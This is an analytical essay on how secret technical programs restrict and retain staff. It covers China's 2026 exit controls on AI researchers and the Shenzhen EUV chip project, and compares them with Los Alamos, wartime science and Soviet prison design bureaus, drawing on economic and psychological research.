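In 2025, Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not ban such trips. The Wall Street Journal reported this advice, and *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, also mentions it. Some private-sector engineers also had to report their foreign trips but did not always need approval.

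In December 2025 Meta bought Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, for about $2 billion. Manus had begun in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that China's commerce ministry and other agencies opened an inquiry in January 2026 into whether the deal broke rules on foreign investment, technology exports and data. It also reported that in March officials summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for questioning and restricted them from leaving the country, and that on 27 April the state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the sale. A later account describes the founders' exit restrictions as temporary.

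Approval rules for other companies followed in May, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg. They required selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get permission before going abroad. Officials reportedly based the selection on each person's importance to the country, not just on seniority or employer. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on the list or how often officials refuse a request.

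The regulation that took effect on 15 September, by contrast, is a published law. Article 4 of the text issued by China's cabinet (State Council, 2026) gives three grounds for stopping a citizen from leaving the country.

| Ground | Who decides | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
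| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | State Council departments or, after verification, the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after return |
| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other State Council departments | No limit stated |

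The last ground is the most relevant to AI engineers. It seems to require a violation, so knowing something valuable should not be enough for a ban. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control organization, reads it more broadly, as a clear legal basis for banning people who may threaten national security even if they have not broken export rules. The words "other regulations" leave some room for that reading. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that only actual cases would show outsiders how China uses its "wide remit".

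Under Article 6, the deciding authority must give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, but it can withhold both if disclosure might affect national security. An engineer could therefore first learn of a ban at the airport and have no stated reasons to contest. Article 3 affects ordinary scientific travel because it lets officials ask for documents and electronic data to verify a trip's purpose, and makes whoever writes an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy.

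None of these provisions requires AI staff to ask permission for every trip. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) conclude in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation adds no general approval requirement for leaving China. If the reports from May are right, the approval system must rest on some other authority, probably unpublished government instructions.

Late in September, Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need approval from Beijing, even for short trips (carried in The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Officials had already told several people about the rule, but it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone under travel restrictions.

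The approval rules for staff and families are less certain than the regulation. Both accounts come from one news organization, and the industry ministry did not respond to its questions. The accounts are plausible, since Beijing has long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and the heads of state firms, and the Manus case shows that it will restrict private AI founders too.

### Do the controls keep talent?

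The best data on where Chinese AI researchers work come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference whose papers list their authors' employers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 conference, including 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of those 100 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

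A newer and larger Carnegie study, led by Damien Ma, tracked where 10,280 NeurIPS authors studied, took advanced degrees and went to work. According to a wire report in EdexLive, for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved from the United States to China. The report is about China's failure to attract foreigners, so that person is probably meant to be an American, not a returning Chinese researcher. If so, the ratio gives little indication of how many Chinese researchers come home.

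The same study found that researchers who trained in China increasingly stay there, and that Chinese-origin researchers' share of the American research workforce had risen over three years. Both can be true if the field is growing.

The data describe where people worked in 2025, before the 2026 approval rules for private firms, so the rise in staying is not evidence that exit controls work. Most of these researchers had chosen their university or employer years earlier. At most, the figures could reflect some effect of the 2025 advice against visiting the United States, and that advice did not stop anyone from emigrating.

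Chinese AI researchers also began staying in China in greater numbers well before the controls. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* describes an earlier study of NeurIPS authors, in which roughly three-quarters of the Chinese authors worked outside China. Better companies and universities in China are therefore a more likely cause of the change than the controls.

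Many Chinese researchers in the United States avoid trips abroad because they fear American officials will not let them back in, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). This fear works somewhat like an exit control, although nobody designed it as one, and it may keep some researchers in the country while deterring others from coming.

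More recent evidence suggests that the Chinese controls are driving some people away. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, from December 2026, describes founders who still move to Singapore, but more discreetly than before. Some arrive with little more than an idea and give up Chinese state subsidies to build their company abroad from the start. Several recent arrivals, one of whom called China "suffocating", said they would not go back and pointed to the reported restrictions on relatives.

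But the article doesn't say how many founders left or stayed, and people already in Singapore are the most likely to dislike the rules. They were also reacting to news reports, so their statements do not confirm that the family restrictions exist. Many had financial reasons to leave. Chinese AI firms were in a price war at home, and one company expected a valuation 10 to 15 times higher in America than in China. Contractors in Chengdu did most of that company's engineering, so technical staff do not necessarily leave when a founder does.

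The evidence on founders does not contradict the evidence on NeurIPS authors, because the two cover different groups and different years. Exit controls may also have opposite effects on people at different stages of their careers. A senior engineer with a family and a place on the list will find it much harder to leave. A student who is not yet on the list can see that success would put them on it, and can go abroad before that happens or, if already studying abroad, stay there after graduating. The Manus founders were running a company based in Singapore when officials called them to Beijing, which gives Chinese engineers abroad a reason to avoid even a visit home.

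A made-up example shows how a small increase in the share of graduates who go abroad could cancel the gain from keeping senior researchers. Suppose 50 senior AI researchers would emigrate each year without controls and only ten would with them, so the controls keep 40 a year. Suppose also that 500 promising graduates choose each year where to start their careers, and 30 percent go abroad. If the controls raise that share to 38 percent, the country loses 40 more graduates a year. These graduates would contribute less than the senior researchers at first, so the policy would look successful for several years before the loss became apparent.

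Exit bans also do not stop domestic rivals from hiring staff away. DeepSeek lost Guo Daya, a central researcher on its R1 model, to ByteDance, and another early researcher to Tencent. Segye Ilbo reports that Chinese AI companies have therefore turned to stock and other equity pay to retain staff.

A fair test would follow restricted and unrestricted researchers of similar standing for several years. Outsiders cannot do this while the list of restricted researchers is secret, and those researchers might stop publishing and so disappear from conference data. But outsiders can track what new Chinese graduates do, including whether those who finish degrees abroad after 2026 return to China less often than earlier graduates did.

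## Control of communication and identity

An engineer barred from leaving the country can still send a file abroad in seconds. To prevent that, a secret program has to control what its staff write, say and carry, and sometimes the names they use.

### What each measure protects

Mail censorship guards mainly against careless remarks about the work or its location. Two people who have agreed on a harmless-looking phrase beforehand can easily get past a censor. At wartime Los Alamos, staff left outgoing letters unsealed so that a censor could read them. Feynman recalled that censoring mail inside the United States was illegal, so the authorities had to present the arrangement as voluntary. His wife liked to send him coded letters to solve, and the censors wanted her to enclose the key because they couldn't tell a puzzle from a real cipher.

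Cover addresses hide where staff live. Everyone at Los Alamos shared a post office box in Santa Fe, and workers at China's Base 083 were supposed to give relatives a box number. A cover story serves the same purpose in conversation. It only has to satisfy casual curiosity, but the whole family has to tell the same one.

False names matter most for well-known specialists, whose presence can reveal what a program is for. Niels Bohr, perhaps the most famous nuclear physicist alive at the time, traveled to Los Alamos as Nicholas Baker. In China, Wang Ganchang went by Wang Jing for 17 years, probably for the same reason.

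A modern phone can record images, sound and its owner's movements. Making staff leave phones in a locker at the door protects a program's conversations and documents much better than it hides the program's existence, because the phones still record where their owners go every morning. In January 2018, an Australian student noticed that the public map of a fitness app, Strava, showed the outlines of military bases where soldiers had gone running.

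Disconnecting a computer network from the internet stops foreign hackers from reaching it directly and staff from emailing files out, but staff can still carry files out by hand. Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from such a network onto discs and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010.

Limits on publication range from an official review of each paper to a complete ban. They keep technical results from rivals, but a sudden stop in publication can reveal that secret work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

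### Information going out and information coming in

Nearly all of these measures restrict outgoing information. A program can enforce them strictly and still let its staff read everything published outside, for instance by copying journals onto its internal network. Similarly, from the early 1950s, the Moscow institute VINITI printed summaries of the world's scientific literature for Soviet researchers who seldom met a foreigner.

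Some controls on outgoing information also reduce what comes in. An engineer without a phone or an internet connection can't look up an error message at their desk. This is mostly an inconvenience, since they can usually search from another room or ask a librarian.

Conversation with outsiders is harder to preserve than reading because it requires information to flow both ways. A good technical question reveals what the asker is working on and where they are stuck. A program that lets no information out therefore loses these conversations, even if it doesn't limit what its staff read.

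### The Shenzhen chipmaking project

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) is the most detailed recent account of such controls. It describes a laboratory in Shenzhen that is trying to copy the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print tiny circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and export controls have kept them out of China. According to Reuters, former ASML engineers secretly built a prototype at the laboratory.

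A veteran Chinese engineer from ASML received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound he recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by their false names at work. A second person confirmed that recruits received false identity cards and said this was meant to hide their identities from other workers in the facility. Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what the team was building or that its members were there.

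The aliases evidently didn't fool people who had once shared an office. They would work better against anyone who knew the engineers only by name, such as a junior colleague or a foreign investigator with a list of former ASML staff. ASML had reason to keep such a list because its employees' confidentiality agreements continue after they leave. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer for stealing trade secrets, although he filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing.

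About 100 recent graduates take apart components from ASML's EUV machines and an older type of machine, then try to put them back together. A camera films each desk to document the work, and graduates who reassemble a component get a bonus. The filming could also discourage theft, but Reuters' sources didn't give that as the reason.

Stricter rules apply to employees of Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the wider effort. Its semiconductor teams often sleep at their workplace and are not allowed to go home during the working week. Teams with more sensitive tasks have limited access to phones. Huawei also keeps the teams apart under a need-to-know rule. One source said, "They don't know what the other teams work on." These details describe Huawei's sites across the country, and it isn't clear how many also apply to the Shenzhen laboratory.

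In return, a drive begun in 2019 to recruit chip experts from abroad offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home, according to government policy documents that Reuters reviewed. Two other people said that some recruits with foreign citizenship got Chinese passports without giving up their own, although China officially doesn't allow dual citizenship.

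The team completed the prototype in early 2025. It can generate EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The main difficulty was the optics, because the team couldn't get mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. Semafor judged in *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) that the prototype would change little in the near term.

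Almost everything known about life inside the project comes from people Reuters didn't name, two of whom supplied most of the account. The Chinese government and Huawei didn't respond to questions. The Global Times, a newspaper close to the Communist Party, attacked the story for relying on unnamed sources but, according to Asia Times, didn't deny that the laboratory exists. The use of false names is the best-supported detail because two people described it separately.

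The project has not stopped Chinese researchers from publishing on EUV light sources. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, returned to China in 2021. His team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months and, in March 2025, published a paper on generating the light. Reuters names him as one of the project's recruits from abroad, but Asia Times found no public evidence connecting him to the Shenzhen laboratory. Open university research can therefore continue alongside a secret project in the same field, and it draws less attention to the project than a sudden halt in publication would.

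The prototype's progress can't be credited to isolation. Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, and the team also had parts from older ASML machines and a government willing to pay. ASML's slower pace, nearly two decades from its first prototype to commercial chips, isn't evidence about the value of secrecy, because ASML had no finished machine to copy. If the project fails, the failure couldn't be clearly attributed to isolation either, because export controls on optics would be enough to explain it.

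### What keeping a secret does to people

Psychologists have studied two ways in which a secret might wear people down. One is the effort of keeping it out of conversation. In 2014 Critcher and Ferguson published four experiments in which people gave a short mock interview. Participants had to conceal their sexual orientation in three of the experiments and avoid certain words in the fourth.

Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019) explain that the interviewer asked about the ideal dating partner of heterosexual participants, who therefore had to watch for every "he" or "she". Afterwards, people who had been concealing something did worse on tests of reasoning, self-restraint and physical stamina. In the experiment with banned words, those who had to avoid common ones such as "don't" did worse on the Stroop task, which usually involves naming the color of a word's ink while ignoring its meaning.

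Critcher and Ferguson also tested changing one's speech separately from monitoring it. Participants who had to insert specific words or add false details, without watching for anything forbidden, showed no measurable loss. If that is right, telling a rehearsed cover story should be less tiring than constantly checking for slips. Calling an old colleague by a false name all day seems closer to constant checking, because the speaker has to stop themselves from using the real name out of habit.

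These results come from a line of research that has replicated badly, so they need caution. Many psychologists once thought that self-control drew on a limited supply that a few minutes of effort could use up. In 2016 more than 20 laboratories jointly tested a standard version of this idea on over 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. The laboratories used a different task from the interview experiments, which could still be right, but losses of this kind in a laboratory are weak evidence about a whole career.

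The other possible burden is thinking about the secret when nobody is asking. *The Experience of Secrecy* (Slepian, Chun and Mason, 2017) reports ten studies covering more than 13,000 secrets. In each of the first three, 200 people reviewed a list of 38 common types of secret, such as an infidelity, a theft or a hidden debt. At least 96 percent of each group currently had at least one. The average participant had 13 and had never told anyone about five of them.

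In the second and third studies, participants estimated how often in the past 30 days they had hidden each secret from someone in conversation, and how often they had found themselves thinking about it when that person wasn't there. They also rated the secret's effect on their well-being, from −6 (worse) to 6 (better). These thoughts were more common than hiding. People who had them more often reported lower well-being, but how often people hid the secret did not independently predict it. The third study found the same pattern for physical health.

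Participants who already felt low may have thought about their secrets more, which would produce the same correlation. Slepian and colleagues followed some people over time and report that these thoughts predicted lower well-being, but that lower well-being did not predict the thoughts. *The Nature and Consequences of Mind-Wandering to Secrets* reports a two-week diary study of 240 people and a one-week study that questioned 207 people during the day. Participants felt worse when a secret came to mind unprompted, but not when they chose to think about it. In the second study, they still felt worse about two hours later.

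Secrets can also tire people by making them feel alone. In seven experiments, Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky compared thinking about a secret with thinking about something others simply didn't know. Thinking about a secret made people feel more isolated and more torn between hiding it and being close to others, and this made them more tired. The fatigue also affected how well they did on tasks and how long they kept at them.

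These findings may not apply to an engineer in a secret laboratory. The list of 38 types of secret included discontent at work and secret employment, but it left out secrets kept on someone else's behalf, which Slepian, Chun and Mason thought might work very differently. Private secrets often reflect badly on the person keeping them, as Slepian, Kirby and Kalokerinos (2020) note, and much of the harm may come from shame. A weapons designer may be proud of the work and can talk about it all day with colleagues, which someone hiding an affair usually can't do.

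Other differences make a work secret worse. People can choose to confess a private secret, but an engineer who tells their spouse about secret work may go to prison. An engineer who privately thinks the program is wrong, perhaps because it breaks a treaty, has a shameful secret as well as an official one. Compartmentalization also removes some of the relief of talking to colleagues, since most of them aren't allowed to hear about the problem either.

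The findings give some reason to think that secrecy may be less tiring for staff who live in a closed city. They spend most of their time among people who know roughly what the town does, while staff who go home to an open city have to watch what they say every evening. But closed residence also cuts people off from everyone else. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two groups.

### Working in a room without a phone

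American intelligence staff work under a much milder version of these rules. According to Federal News Network, the vast majority work in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), secure offices that ban mobile phones and other devices. They go home at night, but during the day a child's school can't reach them on their own phone, and they can't work remotely on anything secret.

In *Moving to the Unclassified*, a 2018 study from the research institute RAND, Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues asked whether intelligence agencies could move some work out of secure rooms. They reviewed research on remote work, examined seven federal agencies that do some work outside government buildings, and interviewed staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. They found no law against doing unclassified work elsewhere. The obstacles were agency policies,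 technology, and managers' doubts about employees they couldn't see.

The likely advantages of moving work out, according to RAND's study, include easier recruitment, higher retention and better access to outside experts. The study doesn't quantify any of these, and warns that the change might not save money overall. Access to outside experts is the most relevant advantage for a secret technical program, because it affects the quality of the work as well as the comfort of the staff.

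The evidence has not improved much since. INSA's *Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023), a paper from an association of intelligence agencies and contractors, notes that none of the many studies of remote work had looked specifically at cleared intelligence staff. The association's announcement, *New Paper Offers Recommendations to Reimagine SCIF Life*, claims that the best of these people are increasingly reluctant to compromise on lifestyle. The claim is plausible, but it comes from organizations that compete for the same workers and want the rules to change. The announcement recommends bonuses for working in a SCIF, better computers, and areas where staff can use the internet for personal messages.

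### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Gross's study of secret patents measured what outsiders lose when they can't see an invention. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured how much scientists themselves lose when they are cut off from work elsewhere. The First World War split scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

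The separation delayed journals and reduced meetings between scientists. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. There were 443 large international scientific congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918, and the boycott kept German scientists out of many later congresses.

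The share of scientists' citations that went to new work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent, relative to work from their own country. They went on citing the enemy's prewar papers as before, so Iaria and colleagues conclude that most of them didn't know about the newer research, rather than that they refused to cite it out of spite.

To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 and counted their papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had depended on the other camp's best research with fields that had depended on research at home. For example, before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to top research went to the other camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, but the break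 with Germany could harm the biochemists' work much more.

The estimates imply that after 1914, American biochemists published about 33 percent fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as the biologists'. The estimated fall for Italian physicists, who had relied on foreign work more than almost anyone, was about 55 percent compared with a field that had used only top research from its own country. Scientists in the affected fields also produced less work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination.

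Scientists with above-median output before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as those below the median. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because scientists who publish little have less to lose. But the losses were also at least twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1 percent of foreign research as for those who had depended on the top 3 or 5 percent. Iaria and colleagues infer that the best scientists make the most use of the best new work.

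War disrupts science in many ways besides cutting off contact. The results held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for deaths and fighting in each country, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on poison gas. Scientists who had relied on foreign work were also no more likely to have died. These checks make the loss of contact a convincing explanation, although they can't rule out every difference between the fields.

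The war restricted reading and meeting at the same time, so the study can't show how much damage each restriction did. The timing is weak evidence that meetings matter. By 1921 German journals were arriving much faster than in 1917, while many conferences still excluded German scientists, and output in the affected fields stayed low. But output was still low in 1930, several years after the boycott ended, so the early losses may simply have lasted.

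A secret team that can read outside research but not discuss it with outsiders should lose less than these scientists did, because it would get new papers on the day they appeared instead of a year and a half later. It would still miss what doesn't reach print, such as failed attempts and the small adjustments that make a published method work. An ordinary researcher can email a paper's author to ask about these, but a member of a secret team may have to spend weeks rediscovering the answer. If the wartime pattern applies, this delay would hurt the team's best people most, and they would also have been the hardest to recruit.

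## Recruiting and keeping people under isolation

People accept isolation for pay, for interesting work, out of duty or belief, or because the state compels them. Most secret programs have relied on several of these reasons at once. The mix affects who joins and what happens when one reason weakens.

### The price of bad conditions

Workers usually want extra pay for a job with unpleasant conditions. Economists call this extra pay a compensating wage differential. For any one person, it is the amount that would make the job as attractive as their best alternative. People differ a lot in how much they would need, so the extra pay an employer has to offer depends on how many people it wants to hire.

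Suppose 100 engineers could do the work of an isolated laboratory, and each now earns $200,000 a year. Twenty of them wouldn't mind the isolation and would come for the same salary. Another 20 would want 25 percent more, another 20 would want 50 percent more, and the remaining 40 would want at least double or wouldn't come at all. If everyone gets the same salary, a laboratory that needs 40 engineers must pay each of them $250,000, or $10 million a year in total. A laboratory that needs 60 must pay each of them $300,000, or $18 million in total. The last 20 engineers therefore add $8 million, or $400,000 each, because hiring them also means a raise for the 40 who would have come for less. Individual salaries would avoid some of this, but people who live and eat together tend to find out what their neighbors earn.

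The premium also changes over a career. An engineer who needs 25 percent extra at 26 may need far more at 36, with a child at school or an ill parent. A signing bonus, like those in the Shenzhen chipmaking project, rewards people for joining rather than for staying. When the pay falls short, people leave if they can. Otherwise they may take second jobs, as many Russian nuclear specialists did in the 1990s.

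### What scientists give up in order to publish

Nobody seems to have measured the pay premium for full isolation. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) gives the best-known estimate for one part of it, the loss of open science.

Comparing salaries at open and secretive firms would be misleading, because strong scientists get better offers from both. Suppose a strong biologist has offers of $100,000 from an open firm, which lets staff publish, and $125,000 from a secretive one, which doesn't, while an average biologist has offers of $72,000 and $90,000 from the same firms. If the strong biologist joins the open firm and the average one joins the secretive firm, a salary survey would show the open firm paying 11 percent more, even though it offered each of them 20 percent less than the secretive firm did.

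Stern avoided this problem by asking postdoctoral biologists about all their job offers, including those they turned down, and comparing the offers each person received. Employers that let scientists take part in open science offered lower pay, and other researchers usually quote the difference as about 25 percent. At that rate, a closed employer would have to pay about a third more than an open one. The result held when Stern left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

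The sample was small, and the comparison could use only biologists with more than one offer. Offers also differ in other ways. For example, a young company that forbids publication may pay more to make up for the risk that it will go bankrupt.

Later work found that the premium varies widely between people. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach found that scientists who cared more about money needed a smaller premium to give up publishing. Those who valued publications mainly as a way to get jobs also needed less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists needed more. A version published in 2014 surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering, and many said they would give up publishing for no extra pay. These findings come from survey answers, whereas Stern's biologists had real offers, and people may misjudge what they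 would do.

If the finding about ability is right, the 20 engineers in the example who would join without a pay premium are probably not the best 20. High pay can attract stronger engineers, but it appeals most to those who care about money, and a rival can outbid the program for them.

The 25 percent figure can't be applied directly to AI engineers. Stern's biologists were leaving academic training in the 1990s, when a publication record was their way back to a university. Many AI engineers have never wanted a university post, and the figure is irrelevant to those who don't care about publishing. Much of their pay can also come as shares, which a comparison of salaries would miss. Biologists who joined secretive firms still went home at night and could resign, so a researcher who cares about publishing would presumably require a larger premium for isolation than for a publication ban alone.

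### Well-paid work in remote camps

Pay can persuade people to accept bad conditions without making the conditions less harmful. Mines in Western Australia pay high wages to workers who fly to remote camps for a week or more at a time and then fly home for a break. In 2018 Parker, Fruhen and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 of these fly-in fly-out workers for the state's Mental Health Commission. On a standard questionnaire about recent symptoms such as nervousness and hopelessness, 33 percent had high or very high distress. The rate was 17 percent in a comparison group of people from broadly similar backgrounds who did not do such work.

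The work may not have caused the whole difference, but if it did, it would be responsible for the distress of about one worker in six. Unhappy workers may have been more likely to volunteer for the survey, and people with debts or a failing marriage may be more likely to take a well-paid job far away. But workers who couldn't bear the life had probably already quit, which would make the rate look too low. Another 2018 study, by Bowers and colleagues, found high distress in 28 percent of 1,124 workers at remote mining and construction sites, compared with about 11 percent of Australian adults. That comparison is weaker because mine workers are mostly men of working age.

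These jobs combine distance from home with long stints on site. In the survey, workers with shorter stints, or with as much time at home as at the camp, generally had better mental health than those who worked four weeks and had one week off. Distance is unlikely to explain the difference, because all of them traveled to remote sites, but workers with good rosters may also have had employers who were better in other ways.

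Distance is probably easier to bear when families come along, as they often did on the Third Front. A rotating camp separates workers from their families by design, so its distress rates are a poor guide to life in a closed city. Those rates are more relevant to the Huawei chip teams who may not go home during the working week.

The Australian studies don't measure the effects of secrecy, since miners can phone home and talk about their work. American intelligence staff in secure rooms must keep secrets but don't work far from home, and nobody seems to have compared their distress with that of similar workers elsewhere. Adding the mining figures to the psychological findings on secrets would not give a reliable estimate of the combined effect, because someone who is away for weeks and can't say why may suffer more than the sum of the two.

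### Interesting work and duty

Some people accept isolation because they can't do the work anywhere else. A weapons designer has few lawful employers, and a secret program may own the only equipment of its kind. Wilhelmy (1999) wrote *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* on behalf of the laboratory's Fellows, a group of its scientists. The report argues that totalitarian states may be able to force their best scientists into weapons work, but a laboratory in a democracy has to compete for them. Many recruits came to Los Alamos for its open research, and some later found weapons problems just as challenging.

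Bill Press, the laboratory's deputy director, called basic research "the hook" that attracted people. Fleck (2000), in *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting*, reported that basic research received only 7.4 percent of the budget, which Press considered far too little. A fully closed laboratory has no open research to attract people with, so it has to persuade them to join before they can see the work, as the recruiters for Hanford and Oak Ridge did. Interest in the work also weakens when the hard problem is solved and routine production begins, or when outside laboratories get equal equipment.

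Recruiting people through a sense of duty costs the state less than recruiting them with pay, but duty depends on beliefs that events can change. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one. He left Los Alamos and agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason. He is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished. The others evidently had enough reasons to stay, including curiosity and the continuing war with Japan. Many more left in the months after Japan surrendered.

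### The American weapons laboratories after 1999

Scientists at the American weapons laboratories were used to discussing their work with colleagues around the world, but controls on them tightened within months. In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a physicist born in Taiwan, amid suspicions that he had given nuclear secrets to China. Prosecutors never proved espionage. After nine months in solitary confinement, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologized to him. In May 2000, while Lee was in jail, Los Alamos staff found that two hard drives containing weapons data were missing. The drives turned up behind a photocopier the following month.

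The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, and Congress responded with polygraph tests, limits on visitors from "sensitive" countries and other new security rules. These measures quickly affected foreign scientists, who worked only on unclassified research. Los Alamos had 459 of them in technical posts. By June 1999, according to Wilhelmy, the laboratory had kept several out of their own offices and stopped others from applying for jobs they were qualified to do. Some of the best senior staff had decided not to recruit foreigners, whose future there was uncertain.

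That year the laboratory chose five candidates, all foreign, for its most prestigious postdoctoral fellowship. Three refused, including the top two, who gave the situation at Los Alamos as their reason. Five people are a tiny sample, and the Fellows were campaigning against the restrictions. But the laboratory could not easily replace foreigners with Americans. None of the 24 applicants for a postdoctoral job it advertised in nuclear materials was a US citizen.

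Chinese American employees also felt under suspicion. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that there were "real morale problems" and that one senior Chinese American scientist had quit Los Alamos because of the atmosphere. Richardson set up the DOE Task Force Against Racial Profiling, which published its findings in its *Final Report* (2000).

Among staff with clearances, the polygraph caused the most anger. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000) describes employees at the Livermore laboratory wearing buttons that read "JUST SAY NO TO THE POLYGRAPH". Some asked why the country had trusted them to win the Cold War but no longer trusted them. Others talked of stock options in Silicon Valley, and several expected many scientists to quit. The Department of Energy later cut the number of people it planned to test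 to about 800, but one manager asked what would stop a future secretary from testing all 13,000 employees.

After the hard drives disappeared, two former members of Congress, Baker and Hamilton, reviewed what had happened. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), they reported a "devastating effect" on morale and productivity at Los Alamos, though they relied on interviews and a questionnaire and did not measure output. For example, some staff couldn't run programs that took longer than the time between bathroom breaks, presumably because they weren't allowed to leave the computer unattended. Baker and Hamilton also warned that fear of prosecution was making employees less candid with inspectors, and they recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy so that people could report mistakes.

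The Commission on Science and Security, chaired by John Hamre, examined all of the department's laboratories and reported in 2002 that the new measures had badly damaged cooperation between scientists and security staff. Hamre wrote in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that morale had declined, especially at the weapons laboratories, and that the rules had also affected laboratories with very different security needs. He warned that the government could lose top scientists.

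Hamre also reports that foreign students grew from 16 to 19 percent of staff at the unclassified laboratories between 1996 and 2000. This shows how much the laboratories depended on foreigners, but it is not evidence that the controls drove them away, because the share rose and most of those years came before the controls. The commission's summary gives no departure rates for any group.

Other causes could explain much of the recruiting trouble. Fleck reports that Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, hired fewer than 100 people in 2000, down from more than 400 the year before, because of budget problems. Private companies were offering graduates signing bonuses and stock options at the height of the internet boom. The controls probably made a difficult market worse, but nobody separated their effect from that of the other causes. One senior Energy Department official told the panel of the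 House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence that recruiting was already so hard that the polygraph would make no difference.

The security officials had good reasons for wanting stricter rules. An earlier White House panel had analyzed about 115 investigations and reports from 1979 to 1999 and repeatedly found the same serious weaknesses. In 1994 inspectors discovered that nothing at Los Alamos prevented staff from moving secret data to an unclassified computer, and nobody fixed the problem. The offense Lee admitted involved using an unsecured computer to copy secret information onto a tape. The House intelligence committee's panel, led by a former CIA counterintelligence chief, also thought suspending foreign visits had worked as "shock therapy". Managers had begun to take the threat from visitors seriously.

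The panel contrasted the laboratories with the National Security Agency, whose mathematicians are just as accomplished but accept polygraphs and tight security as a normal part of the job. The panel's explanation was that they had lived with the rules since their first day, which suggests that scientists mind a sudden change more than strict rules themselves. But mathematicians who couldn't tolerate a polygraph presumably refused to join the agency, whereas a laboratory that imposes the same rules later has to deal with objectors who already work there.

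### Soviet prison design bureaus

A program that can force people to work does not have to persuade them to join. From around 1930, the Soviet secret police put arrested engineers to work in prison design bureaus, which inmates called *sharashkas*. Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitri Grigorovich designed the I-5 fighter, which flew in 1930, in one of the first of these bureaus. The state freed both men the next year.

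Andrei Tupolev, the Soviet Union's leading aircraft designer, was arrested in 1937 and later led a team at a prison bureau in Moscow. Leonid Kerber, who worked under him, described life there in a memoir. Prisoners had clean beds, good food and tobacco, and some received occasional family visits. These privileges were valuable mainly because the alternative was a labor camp, and prisoners knew they could be sent back. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, joined Tupolev's team after months at a Siberian gold mine that had nearly killed him.

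Release was the main reward. Vladimir Petlyakov's team at the same bureau designed a high-altitude fighter, then had about six weeks to turn it into a dive bomber. The authorities freed Petlyakov in 1940, and Soviet factories built more than 11,000 of his Pe-2 bombers. Tupolev's bomber, the Tu-2, first flew in January 1941, and the authorities freed him that July, a few weeks after Germany invaded.

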